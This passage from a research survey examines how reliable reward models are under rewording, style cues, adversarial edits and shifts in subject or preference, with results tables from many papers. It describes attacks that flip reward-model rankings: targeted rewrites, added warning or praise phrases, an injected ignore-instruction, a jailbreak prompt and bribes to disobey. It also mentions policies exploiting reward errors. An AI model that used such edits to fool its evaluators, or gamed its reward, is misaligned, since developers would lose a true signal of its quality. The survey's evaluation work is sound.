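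An altered response may deserve a lower score, since nobody wants ten quotation marks around an answer. Wu and colleagues therefore compared rankings, which should survive if both responses change in the same way. These are some of the results, averaged over the ten models:

| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks around the prompt and both responses | 88% | 88% |
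| The comment "# bad" after each line of both programs | 91% | 89% |
| Format of the final answer swapped between two mathematics solutions | 89% | 79% |
| Better response pasted above the prompt, with an instruction to ignore it | 88% | 71% |
| Prompt encoded by shifting each letter 13 places | 88% | 66% |
| Each program pasted below the other, where it never runs | 91% | 43% |
| "# bad" after each line of the right program, "# good" after each line of the wrong one | 91% | 32% |

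Adding "# bad" to both programs lowers the reward model's accuracy by only 2 points because most of the comment's effect on the two scores cancels. Adding "# bad" to the correct program and "# good" to the incorrect one lowers accuracy by 59 points, although comments don't affect what a program does.

Changes to the prompt can also lower accuracy substantially if they make the question almost unreadable. Shifting each letter by two places lowered accuracy by 26 points, compared with 22 for a more common cipher. The paper's printed explanation of the two-place cipher wrongly gives the shift as 13, which may account for some of the difference.

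Everyday noise usually lowered accuracy less. Deleting a word from the prompt and from each response lowered it by about 2 points, while paraphrasing lowered it by 8 to 16 points for most models. Replacing letters with lookalikes from other alphabets was an exception. Human readers can't see the difference, but most models lost 20 to 39 points.

Models differed widely in how much their accuracy changed. One jailbreak prompt (a prompt designed to elicit harmful answers) lowered a 70-billion-parameter judge's accuracy on safety pairs from 91% to 8%, but changed the accuracy of four other models by 4 points or less. Among the seven models that aren't judges, the one that did best on the original pairs lost first place under 18 of the 28 changes.

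### Searching for a rewording that works

Wu and colleagues chose their paraphrases without looking at the scores. *Preference Instability in Reward Models*, by contrast, describes two ways to search for edits that flip a correct ranking. Under its definition, an edit counts only if people would still prefer the same response afterwards.

The first search finds the five tokens (words or parts of words) in each response that most affect the score gap. GPT-4o then rewrites the text at those positions without changing its meaning. This repeats until the ranking flips, or up to 15 times. The second search adds a warning to the better response, such as "Despite appearing correct, this content could encourage unsafe behavior", and praise to the worse one. It tries up to five such combinations. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* gives these flip rates for pairs that the models had ranked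 correctly:

| Reward model | Anthropic harmlessness pairs, rewritten | Anthropic harmlessness pairs, added phrases | TruthfulQA, rewritten | TruthfulQA, added phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 41.0% | 36.0% | 63.1% | 85.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B | 37.8% | 33.1% | 64.1% | 71.9% |
| Beaver-7B | 53.2% | 76.0% | 60.0% | 99.4% |

These are worst-case rates, so an ordinary paraphrase would flip far fewer pairs. The rates for TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, are especially hard to interpret. Before any edits, the two Skywork models ranked only 28% of its pairs correctly, well below chance, and they may have ranked many of those correctly by narrow margins. The added phrases also fit the definition poorly, because a reader could reasonably trust an answer less if it ends with a warning.

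Rewording the task causes similar problems for reward models that score a robot's behaviour from images. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports that general-purpose models' verdicts on the same behaviour often changed when the instruction was paraphrased. Models trained specifically as reward models were much more stable. This stability doesn't show that they were accurate, since a model can be consistently wrong.

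### When the wrong answer looks better

Most of the changes in *reWordBench* apply to both responses. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, varied the style of each response separately. For each prompt, they prepared a right and a wrong answer in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting, such as headings and lists. Crossing them gives nine comparisons:

| | Wrong, concise | Wrong, detailed | Wrong, detailed with Markdown |
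|---|---|---|---|
| Right, concise | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Right, detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Right, detailed with Markdown | Easy | Easy | Normal |

Comparisons are easy when the right answer has the more elaborate style and hard when the wrong answer does. For example, one reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. It gave 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" wrongly changed to "entanglement", and 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong sentence.

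The best model overall in 2024, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, was right in 46.6% of hard comparisons, slightly worse than guessing. It was right in only 28.4% of the hard comparisons in mathematics and 30.7% of those in code.

The three accuracies give a rough idea of how much style counts compared with correctness. In the earlier formula for accuracy, $\Phi(\Delta/s)$, a bonus $b$ for a more elaborate style widens or narrows the gap $\Delta$ between right and wrong answers:

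$$\text{easy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta+b}{s}\right), \qquad \text{normal} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{s}\right), \qquad \text{hard} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta-b}{s}\right).$$

If $b/\Delta$ is 1, a more elaborate style raises the reward as much as being correct does. The last column estimates this ratio from the published accuracies, treating all subjects as one. The V2 results come from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), and the Gemma result from *Patterning in Practice* (2026).

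| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Style bonus relative to correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 1.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B, trained on the older Skywork pairs | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 1.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% | 0.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% | 0.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% | 0.2 |
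| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% | 0.1 |

The best models now nearly always score the right answer higher, even when the wrong one looks better. But the 2026 Gemma model, trained on the older pairs, is as biased as the models from 2024, which suggests that the improvement depends on the training data. Model size matters too, since the smallest V2 model is barely better than chance on hard comparisons.

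### Damage that accuracy doesn't show

A change can weaken a reward model's preference without reversing it. Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Auditor*, test for this with the Bradley–Terry probability of the labelled choice. For pair $i$, let $M_i$ be that probability before the change and $M'_i$ the probability after it. The test uses the differences $D_i = M_i - M'_i$ over $n$ pairs:

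$$d = \frac{\bar{D}}{\mathrm{sd}(D)}, \qquad t = d\,\sqrt{n}.$$

Suppose average confidence over 100 pairs falls from 0.80 to 0.74, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.15. The effect size $d$ is 0.4, and $t$ is 4. If no pair's confidence crosses 0.5, accuracy hasn't changed. Comparing each pair with itself makes the test more sensitive because it removes the variation between easy and difficult pairs.

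If the change had no systematic effect, each difference would be equally likely to be positive or negative. The researchers flip the signs of the differences at random $B$ times and count the results, $c$, that are at least as large as the observed $t$. The p-value is $(c+1)/(B+1)$. For example, if $t = 4$ and none of 999 random flips reaches it, the p-value is 0.001. A further correction limits the share of false alarms across many tests.

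The effect size $d$ measures how consistently confidence falls, not how many rankings are likely to flip. If confidence drops by about 0.01 on nearly every pair, $d$ can be very large even though hardly any ranking is likely to change.

Zang and colleagues tested 26 reward models on *RM-Bench*'s chat questions, using five changes to prompts and five to responses. Their results show that confidence fell significantly for 22 models under at least one change, though the paper's text says 21 failed. Response changes caused 66 significant falls and prompt changes caused 41, out of 130 tests each. Translation affected 22 models, synonyms 20 and longer responses 4.

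Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B does well on *RM-Bench*'s hard comparisons, and its confidence rose when responses were longer or had Markdown formatting. Despite its better results on length and formatting, it was no less sensitive to word choice than the 2024 model built on the same Llama version. Synonyms lowered its confidence with an effect size of 0.45, compared with 0.38 for the older model. Some of the effect may come from the test itself, because the right and wrong answers in these chat questions can differ by a single word, and a loose synonym could blur the distinction.

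### How a cue replaces the reason

A reward model learns whatever predicts the labels, even if it isn't the reason for them. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs from the older Skywork training data. When only one response contained a list, that response was chosen 65.5% of the time. For a reward model that used no other information about the responses, the best-fitting bonus for a list would be $\ln(0.655/0.345) = 0.64$. This bonus would reduce the average loss on these pairs from 0.69 to 0.64, so training would favour it.

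If responses with lists won only because their content was better, a model that judged content perfectly would gain nothing from a bonus for lists. The worse a model judges content, the more it gains from such cues. This may be why the 2024 Skywork model did so badly on hard comparisons in mathematics and code.

Accuracy then depends on how often the cue happens to be right in the test. Let $\pi$ be the share of pairs in which the better response has the more elaborate style. Leaving out pairs in the same style,

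$$\text{accuracy} = \pi\,\mathrm{acc}_{\text{easy}} + (1-\pi)\,\mathrm{acc}_{\text{hard}}.$$

The 2024 Skywork model, with accuracies of 89.0% and 46.6%, would score 74% on a test with $\pi = 0.655$. Its accuracy would fall to 68% if style didn't predict the better response ($\pi = 0.5$), and to 61% if the link were reversed ($\pi = 0.345$). The reward model and the labelling rule are the same in all three tests.

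In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the right solution always puts the final answer in a box, and the wrong one always puts it under an "Answer" heading. *reWordBench* swapped the two formats, and one Skywork model's accuracy fell from 95% to 73%, so part of its original score depended on the format.

Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, show how far this can go when a cue is always right in training. A simulated robot has to handle the larger of two cubes. During training the larger cube always has the same colour within a task, for example red when the robot has to pick it up. The test swaps the colours, but the larger cube is still the right choice. Some of the reward models received a numerical description of the scene, and others received images:

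| Task | Numerical, training colours | Numerical, swapped | Images, training colours | Images, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up | 98.0% | 54.0% | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| Push | 100.0% | 98.7% | 100.0% | 61.0% |
| Place | 100.0% | 83.0% | 98.0% | 46.0% |
| Pull | 100.0% | 86.7% | 100.0% | 5.3% |

If a ranking depended only on colour, swapping the colours would reverse every verdict, and the accuracies before and after the swap would add up to 100%. They did when the model learned to judge picking up from images, and they came close for pulling. The numerical models relied on colour less, and hardly at all for pushing.

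More comparisons of the same kind barely helped, because they contain the same coincidence. Training one image model on all four tasks helped more, since the larger cube is red in two of them and blue in the other two. On the picking-up task, accuracy with swapped colours rose from 16.7% to 53.3%. Hwang and colleagues then added the reason for each preference ("the cube is larger") and trained the model, called ReCouPLe, to account for each preference using the features related to that reason. This raised accuracy to 96.0%.

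### Training on paraphrases

In open-ended text, nobody can list every misleading cue in advance. Wu and colleagues instead trained a reward model to give a response and its paraphrase similar scores. For a response $y$ with a human rating $h$ and a paraphrase $\tilde{y}$, the loss is

$$\big(r(x,y) - h\big)^2 + \alpha\,\big(r(x,y) - r(x,\tilde{y})\big)^2.$$

The first term fits the rating, and the second penalizes any difference between the two scores. With $\alpha = 10$ and ratings from HelpSteer2, the results on RewardBench's four categories were:

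| Category | Ordinary training, original pairs | Ordinary training, altered pairs | Paraphrase training, original pairs | Paraphrase training, altered pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

Wu and colleagues emphasize that the gap in accuracy between original and altered pairs on Chat Hard shrank by about half, from 16.6 to 8.7 points. But more than half of that reduction comes from lower accuracy on the original pairs. Accuracy on altered pairs rose by 3 to 4 points in three categories and fell by 2 in safety, which the training data didn't specifically cover.

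The benefit extended to changes other than paraphrasing. On Chat Hard, the average loss from the other changes fell from 17.1 to 8.9 points, while the loss from paraphrasing barely changed. The new reward model also picked better answers in best-of-64, and its choices won up to 59% of comparisons with the ordinary reward model's. The judge was Llama-3-70B, which had also written the paraphrases.

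Training a reward model not to prefer long answers can bias it against them. Fein and colleagues tested reward models on school mathematics problems, pairing a wrong answer with either a right answer of similar length or one almost three times as long. An older model built on DeBERTa could hardly tell right from wrong when the answers were of similar length, but it often chose the right answer when that was the longer one. Several newer models, trained on data curated to remove a preference for long answers, were less accurate when the right answer was long than when the lengths were similar.

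### Is a preference for style an error?

People care about presentation, so a reward model that scores a response higher for a clear list may be predicting their choices correctly. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested this by having a language model exaggerate one feature of a response while keeping the rest as similar as possible. For each feature, three people judged 100 pairs of responses, and the researchers compared the majority's choices with those of four reward models and three language models used as judges.

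Across all five features, the models' choices differed from the human majority's 39.4% of the time. For pairs that differed in list formatting, the reward models disagreed with the majority only about 15% of the time, so people largely share that preference. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed more than half of the time, which is worse than chance. Judges chose flattering responses 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. These figures are imprecise because each feature had only 100 pairs, but Bharadwaj and colleagues' results suggest that preferring lists is mostly legitimate, unlike preferring jargon.

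The objection is weaker when both responses change in the same way. If people like lists, turning both answers into lists should please them about equally, so a flipped ranking is probably an error. The objection is stronger when only one response changes and the two are otherwise equally good, because people can then choose between them only by style. When a user asks for a particular style, as in *RMGAP*, style is part of the task.

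*RM-Bench* is a less clear case because its annotators checked whether answers were correct, not which ones people would choose. A reward model could fail the hard comparisons by accurately predicting that people would prefer a well-presented mistake, but it would still be a poor guide for a policy that is supposed to give correct answers. Fein and colleagues found that adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers lowered reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. People may also prefer confident answers, but in these comparisons the confident answer was wrong.

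## What happens when the subject or the difficulty of the task changes?

Reliable preference pairs are easier to collect for recipes and school mathematics than for legal advice or research proposals. Developers therefore want reward models that still work on subjects and levels of difficulty missing from the training data. A reward model can fail on new material because it lacks the ability to judge it, or because it has the ability but applies a rule learned from its training pairs that doesn't fit there.

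### From coding to history

Clymer and colleagues built their 69 distribution shifts around this problem, each with a source dataset for training and a target dataset for testing. In every shift, the reward model is meant to prefer the response that follows the instruction. Their main reward model was Meta's open model LLaMA-30B with a scalar head.

Six categories of shift are "extreme", meaning only that the source and target are far apart. The other two are "probing" shifts, designed to test whether the model has learned a particular wrong rule.

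| Category | Type | Example of source → target |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Extreme | Python programming → US history |
| Difficulty | Extreme | Easy pattern puzzles → hard pattern puzzles |
| Response quality | Extreme | Pairs of poor responses → pairs of better responses |
| Similarity to pretraining text | Extreme | Normal Python → Python with altered syntax |
| Encoding | Extreme | English instructions → Spanish instructions |
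| Context | Extreme | Answering mathematics questions → writing exam questions |
| Unwanted personas | Probing | General instructions → instructions with a bribe to disobey |
| Spurious cues | Probing | Better response is shorter → better response is longer |

Most of these shifts change the prompts and the responses together, since a question about history needs an answer about history. The experiment therefore can't show which change lowers accuracy more.

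The reward model trained on Python ranked 84% of the US history pairs correctly. The reported elicitation of 87% suggests that a model tuned on history would get about 97%, so the Python model's margin over chance was 73% of the history model's.

Average accuracy over all 69 shifts was 66%, but this figure combines two very different results. Clymer and colleagues report the averages for each type relative to a baseline. Converted back to accuracies, they come to roughly 80% for the extreme shifts and 51% for the probing shifts. The table shows what happened when reward models trained on ordinary subjects faced the probing tests:

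| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | Accuracy of choosing the more predictable response | Accuracy after tuning on the test task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Bribes to disobey | 45.6% | 48.3% | 91.9% |
| US history | Requests for an unhelpful answer | 12.4% | 13.8% | 100.0% |
| Python | Requests for a wrong answer | 42.4% | 18.4% | 95.2% |
| Python | Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 58.8% | 40.7% | 93.9% |
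| Pattern puzzles | Trick questions with a tempting wrong answer | 13.2% | 36.8% | 100.0% |
| Pattern puzzles | Users' mistakes that a flatterer would repeat | 94.4% | 51.6% | 96.8% |

An accuracy of 12.4% is much worse than guessing, so the history model must have been applying some rule consistently. The last column suggests that it was capable of following the correct rule.

### What did the reward models learn instead?

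In ordinary training pairs, the response that follows the instruction is usually also more accurate, more helpful and more like internet text, so the labels don't show which of these properties matters. Different responses have these properties only when someone asks for a wrong answer or offers $100 for disobedience.

Clymer and colleagues compared the trained reward model with a simple rule that needs no preference training: choose the response that is more predictable under the original language model (the one with lower perplexity). The two agreed on 70% of the test pairs, which is slightly more often than the reward model chose the response that followed the instruction. The reward model also tended to be inaccurate on the same datasets as the rule, with a correlation of 0.7.

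The reward models may have learned to use predictability as a cue, like the lists and colours in the experiments on style. In the source data for the extreme shifts, the more predictable response was the better one 78% of the time. If so, they should have relied on this cue more when it worked better in training, but the evidence for that was weak (a correlation of 0.2). When the researchers trained on data where the more predictable response was usually worse, the link disappeared but did not reverse. They suggest that features common in pretraining text, such as a helpful or agreeable persona, may be easier for the model to pick up, but they acknowledge that the evidence for this is also weak. It is therefore still unclear why these reward models favoured the responses they did.

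Larger models did better on the extreme shifts but, on average, no better on the probing shifts. The larger models' mistakes also overlapped more with those of the predictability rule. Smaller models were still useful for forecasting how larger ones would do, since the accuracies of a 13-billion-parameter model across the 69 shifts had a correlation of 0.95 with those of the 30-billion-parameter model.

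The GENIES benchmark consists of 15 of the more difficult shifts. By the same conversion as before, ordinary training gives an average accuracy of about 55% on them, compared with 94% for training directly on the target tasks. The best alternative training method that Clymer and colleagues tried was still near or below chance on six of the 15.

### Separating inability from unfamiliarity

A matched model, trained on the new subject, helps to separate the two causes, as in the crossed tests of weak and strong generators. Its remaining errors reflect noisy labels, difficulty or lack of ability. The gap between its accuracy and that of the model trained on another subject shows how much accuracy is lost because the subject is unfamiliar.

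This comparison is misleading if the matched model acquires a new skill during training. Clymer and colleagues suspected this had happened with their ordering puzzles, which give clues such as "F is denser than G" and ask for the second densest of seven materials. After tuning on hard puzzles, even a 7-billion-parameter model got 99% right. It may have learned a method for solving them that the mismatched model lacked. If so, the gap between the two models would include the effect of a missing skill, not just the effect of unfamiliar puzzles.

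A better test is to add only a few examples of the new task. When Clymer and colleagues took six of the 650 training examples from the target data, accuracy on most of the shifts changed completely. Six examples are hardly enough to teach a skill, so the reward models must already have had the ability. On the shift from short to long responses, however, the model still favoured short responses even when 10% of the examples came from the target data. Favouring the short response was still correct in the other 90% of training pairs. Telling a long response from a short one is easy, so a lack of ability can't explain the result.

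### Harder problems in the same subject

In GENIES, greater difficulty alone lowered accuracy moderately. After training on easy pattern puzzles, the reward model got 75% of the hard ones right. The converted scores are about 80% for general instructions and 70% for code. A change in response quality lowered accuracy much more. A reward model trained to choose between poor responses to general instructions was right about 20% of the time on pairs of better responses. In those pairs, the more predictable response was almost always the worse one, and the reward model usually chose it.

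Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) report results that look better in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, but they use a different measure, which is how many problems a language model solves with a reward model's help. They trained reward models on levels 1 to 3 of MATH, a collection of competition problems, and tested them on levels 4 and 5. The reward model scored many solutions to each problem, and the answer with the highest total score won. This weighted vote beat a plain majority vote, and the margin was larger on the harder problems.

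A larger gain on hard problems doesn't prove that the reward model ranks their solutions better, because there is also more room for improvement. The code experiment by Sun and colleagues makes it possible to adjust for this. A reward model trained only on introductory programming problems chose one of 16 programs written by a 34-billion-parameter model:

| | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
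|---|---|---|---|
| A single program works | 19.0% | 5.3% | 2.0% |
| The reward model's choice works | 30.0% | 10.7% | 3.0% |
| At least one of the 16 works | 44.0% | 18.3% | 8.0% |
| Share of the possible gain achieved | 44% | 42% | 17% |

The last row, calculated from the others, hardly changes between introductory and interview problems but falls sharply for competition problems. With a smaller generator and reward model, it rises with difficulty instead. The competition column is based on only 100 problems, and its 17% is one additional problem solved out of a possible six. The selection experiments used only reward models trained on easy problems, so they can't show how much better a model trained on hard problems would have done.

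Reinforcement learning added little on hard problems. With a reward model trained on easy problems, it raised a 7-billion-parameter policy's accuracy from 28.2% to 45.4% on easy problems but only from 12.2% to 14.9% on hard ones, a gain of about seven out of roughly 260 problems. A policy trained without the reward model, using only the correct answers to easy problems, reached 14.1% on hard problems. The reward model and the additional hard problems in training therefore added only about two solved problems together.

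### Leaving a subject out

The earliest of these tests on other subjects comes from OpenAI. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, trained GPT-4-based reward models on MATH and tested them on recent exams, including the American Advanced Placement (AP) exams and the AMC mathematics competitions. The outcome model learned from final answers, and the process model learned from human labels on each step. Each chose the best of 100 solutions:

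| Exam | Questions | Majority vote | Outcome model | Process model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 86.7% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 71.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 82.2% | 77.8% | 86.7% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 32.8% | 49.1% | 53.2% |

Overall, the outcome model beat the majority vote by 63.8% to 61.3%, but its whole advantage came from the AMC, the closest to its training data. On the three AP exams together, it was right 72% of the time, compared with 77% for the majority vote and 84% for the process model. The exams are small, so the outcome model's 11-point deficit in calculus amounts to five questions. Lightman and colleagues conclude only that the process model can tolerate a modest shift.

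The AMC was both the hardest exam and the one where the reward models helped most, so difficulty and familiarity point in opposite directions here. A later test has subjects of similar difficulty. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VersaPRM*, took process models trained on mathematics and applied them to 14 subjects from MMLU-Pro. Llama-3.1-8B wrote 16 solutions to each question, and the researchers compared a vote weighted by the reward model's scores with a plain majority vote. These are the results for eight subjects:

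| Subject | Majority vote | Gain with Math-Shepherd | Gain with Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.4% | 1.7 | 4.8 |
| Physics | 58.5% | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| Chemistry | 58.7% | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Biology | 75.4% | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Psychology | 61.6% | −0.1 | 0.7 |
| Law | 35.9% | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| History | 49.2% | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Philosophy | 44.8% | −0.1 | 0.3 |

Psychology and mathematics were almost equally difficult for the generator, but the Qwen reward model added 0.7 points in psychology and 4.8 in mathematics. It added almost nothing in law, where there was plenty of room for improvement. The subject therefore mattered more than the difficulty. However, each subject had only about 150 questions, so even the largest gain represents only seven questions.

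Zeng and colleagues then trained a process model on solutions from all 14 subjects, using questions that were not in the test. On law questions, it beat the majority vote by 7.9%, compared with 1.3% for the Qwen model. This suggests that a lack of suitable training was the main problem, although the new model may also have learned some law.

Training on other subjects can make a reward model worse than no training. In *RM-OPD*, Su, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained judges from the same 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on pairs from mathematics, code and safety, adding one subject at a time. Each figure averages four benchmark results. Guessing would score below 50% in mathematics and safety because one of those benchmarks has four responses per prompt.

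| Training pairs | Mathematics | Code | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.7% | 62.9% | 59.9% |
| Mathematics | 83.9% | 68.6% | 56.3% |
| Mathematics and code | 84.7% | 70.5% | 55.7% |
| Mathematics, code and safety | 81.8% | 71.8% | 75.2% |
| Only the subject tested | 86.9% | 74.1% | 76.4% |

Training the judge only on mathematics gave it about half the improvement on code that a code specialist achieved. It lowered accuracy on safety, and adding code to the training data didn't help. Safety accuracy rose by 19 points once the training data included safety pairs. In mathematics and code, the better response is usually the correct one. Judging safety pairs also requires recognizing when a refusal is right and when a request only sounds dangerous, which a judge can't learn from mathematics.

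Su and colleagues propose a different method, in which one judge learns to imitate a separate specialist for each subject. After training on all three subjects, this judge beat the untrained model by 11 to 19 points on them. On ordinary chat, which none of the specialists covered, it scored 61.0%, compared with 59.4% for the untrained model and 58.1% for the judge trained on the mixed pairs. On creative writing, it beat the mixed-training judge by 5.3 points when the best response had to win against every alternative, but lost by 2.8 points on simple pairs. Its gains were therefore mostly limited to the training subjects, much as training on more collections of tasks didn't help with unseen agent benchmarks.

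### Tasks that nobody can check

If people can't tell which response is better, they can't measure a reward model's accuracy or provide reliable labels for training a matched model. Researchers simulate this problem with tasks they can check. In weak-to-strong experiments, a small model labels the data in place of a human, and a larger model learns from those labels.

Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, point out that people may face data that is unfamiliar as well as difficult, like a radiologist reading scans from a new machine. They trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, had it label harmlessness comparisons, and used those labels to train a model with 7 billion parameters. GPT-4o then judged the larger model's answers, so the result is a win rate rather than ranking accuracy. The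 measure of success is the share of the gap between weak and strong performance that the larger model closes:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{result with weak labels} - \text{weak model}}{\text{result with true labels} - \text{weak model}}.$$

With win rates of 61.4%, 59.8% and 67.0%, this is (61.4 − 59.8)/(67.0 − 59.8), or 22%. When the small model was trained on harmlessness comparisons, the figure was 23%. The shift seems to have done almost no harm, but the two runs aren't comparable, because the shifted run had three times as many training examples. Helpfulness and harmlessness labels also follow different instructions, so the rule changed along with the inputs. In a separate test on distorted images, where the correct labels stayed the same, the strong model did worse than its weak teacher on 11 of 19 kinds of distortion.

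Clymer and colleagues compare their tests to wind tunnels, which let engineers study an aircraft part before it flies. A failure in such a test shows that a reward model can do well on a distant subject without having learned the intended rule, as the model trained on Python did. It is harder to extrapolate from a success, because a reward model can do well on every task in GENIES by imitating human judgement. When people misjudge a task, imitating their judgement is no longer the same as choosing the better response, and labels that people can check can't be used to tell which of the two the model has learned.

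The experiments with hard mathematics problems come closer to the real situation, because the reward model was trained without labels for the hard problems and the researchers knew the answers. They are relevant to work that someone can eventually verify, but less so to advice whose quality never becomes clear. High average accuracy may not be enough if the reward model is used for training. Clymer and colleagues note that the model would then have to work in the worst case, because the policy may learn to exploit any remaining errors.

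## How can a reward model's error be told from a change in what people prefer?

A reward model may also lose accuracy because the people who label the test pairs have different preferences from those who labelled its training pairs. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT. They divided their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups' comparisons and tested them on the fifth's, leaving out each group in turn. The reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by the labellers whose comparisons they were trained on and 69.6% of those made by the others.

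The 2.8-point loss is one eighth of the model's margin over chance. A real change of audience would probably lower accuracy more, because these groups all came from a team of about 40 contractors who passed the same screening test and followed the same instructions.

Two of these labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so the reward model predicted a labeller's choice about as well as a colleague would have. The best possible reward model might do better than that. If $A$ is the probability that two labellers agree and there are no ties, the highest possible accuracy $M$ at predicting one labeller's choices lies in the range

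$$A \;\le\; M \;\le\; \frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}.$$

The lower limit applies if labellers are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, and the upper limit if they split in the same proportion on every pair. For $A = 0.726$ the range is 72.6% to 83.6%, so a reward model with 72.4% accuracy could be almost as accurate as possible or 11 points below that.

### Helpfulness against harmlessness

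The same people can also judge by a different standard when their instructions change. Ouyang and colleagues told labellers to prioritise helpfulness when they produced training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations.

Bai and colleagues measured how far two such standards, helpfulness and harmlessness, can conflict. They trained reward models on 42,000 comparisons each and varied the share of helpfulness data from 0% to 100%. A model trained only on helpfulness did much worse than chance on harmlessness, and vice versa. For example, when someone asks for help with a bank robbery, the most detailed answer is both the most helpful and the most harmful.

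Noisy labels alone couldn't produce accuracy so far below 50%. But accuracy that low doesn't prove that people's preferences changed, because Clymer and colleagues' history model also scored far below chance even though the intended rule stayed the same throughout.

Models trained on a mixture learned both standards. One score per response was enough because a reward model can score detailed answers higher when the request is ordinary and refusals higher when it is dangerous. Bai and colleagues suggest that the models do something like this, and found that a model's internal representations contain the information needed to tell the two kinds of prompt apart. A detector fitted only to helpfulness prompts gave harmful prompts a higher "unfamiliarity" score than helpfulness prompts about 85% of the time. Adding ten harmful examples raised this to 94%.

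Larger models also lost less accuracy from the conflict. Giving harmlessness ten times as much weight in training lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% for the smallest model, with 13 million parameters, and by 1.5% for the largest, with 52 billion. Much of the apparent conflict between the two standards therefore came from a gap in the training data, because the helpfulness-only model was never trained on comparisons that showed when to refuse.

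### When the prompt states the preference

A preference that a user writes in the prompt is part of the input $x$. Asking for a legal definition instead of an explanation for teenagers changes $x$, but the rule that the answer should suit the request stays the same. If a reward model then picks the wrong answer, it has made an error under covariate shift.

Suppose 60% of the users who send a prompt want a short answer and 40% want a long one, but none of them say so. The reward model receives the same input from all of them, so its ranking of the two answers can match the preferences of at most 60%. A change from users who mostly want short answers to users who mostly want long ones is a preference shift, and the reward model can't detect it from the prompt.

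*RMGAP* tests reward models on stated preferences with 1,097 sets of four responses. Each set started from a prompt in an existing collection, such as a request to define armed robbery. Language models answered it in four styles that differed in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. A language model then compared the four responses and wrote a new prompt for each, describing a situation in which that response would be best. The new prompts for armed robbery include a request for a precise definition for legal documents and a request for a conversational explanation for a teenagers' safety workshop. Each new prompt has two paraphrases, which makes 13,164 prompts in all.

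Each response is the right choice for only one of the four prompts. A reward model that ignored the prompt would therefore get exactly 50% of pairs right, even if it judged general quality very well.

| Reward model | Pairs ranked correctly | Best of four chosen | Same ranking for all three wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, ranking all four together | 69.8% | 49.3% | 16.3% |
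| DeepSeek-V3.2, ranking all four together | 67.8% | 46.8% | 10.1% |
| Qwen3-235B, grading each response separately | 58.1% | 34.6% | 40.0% |
| A model that ignores the prompt | 50.0% | 25.0% | 100.0% |

The Skywork model's 70% is well below its 85.7% on *RM-Bench*'s normal comparisons, which suggests that it judges correctness better than suitability. Some of the 30% of cases where it disagrees with the label may be errors in the labels. The label is the response that a language model wrote the prompt for, but a prompt can suit two responses. The researchers checked only a fifth of the sets by hand.

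Developers can also put the labelling standard into the reward model's input. *RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on 50 written principles, such as favouring clear language without jargon. Ten language models tried to answer each prompt according to the principle, four language models ranked the answers, and people checked the rankings. Accuracy ranged from 63.0% for a 2024 Skywork model to 82.5% for GPT-4.1, which had an advantage because it was one of the four models that ranked the answers.

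The paper's own judge, trained to follow written principles, scored 81.9%. A version that saw no principles in training or testing scored 67.4%, so the principles added 14.5 points. They won't always help that much, because a developer has to know the standard and be able to put it into words.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests reward models when the standard is missing. Gemini 3 Flash wrote two answers to each of 2,830 questions, one that met a particular user's needs and one written to ignore them. The reward models saw the question and the answers but not the user's profile. The highest accuracy in any subject was 75.9%, achieved by Gemini 3 Flash, the same model that wrote the answers.

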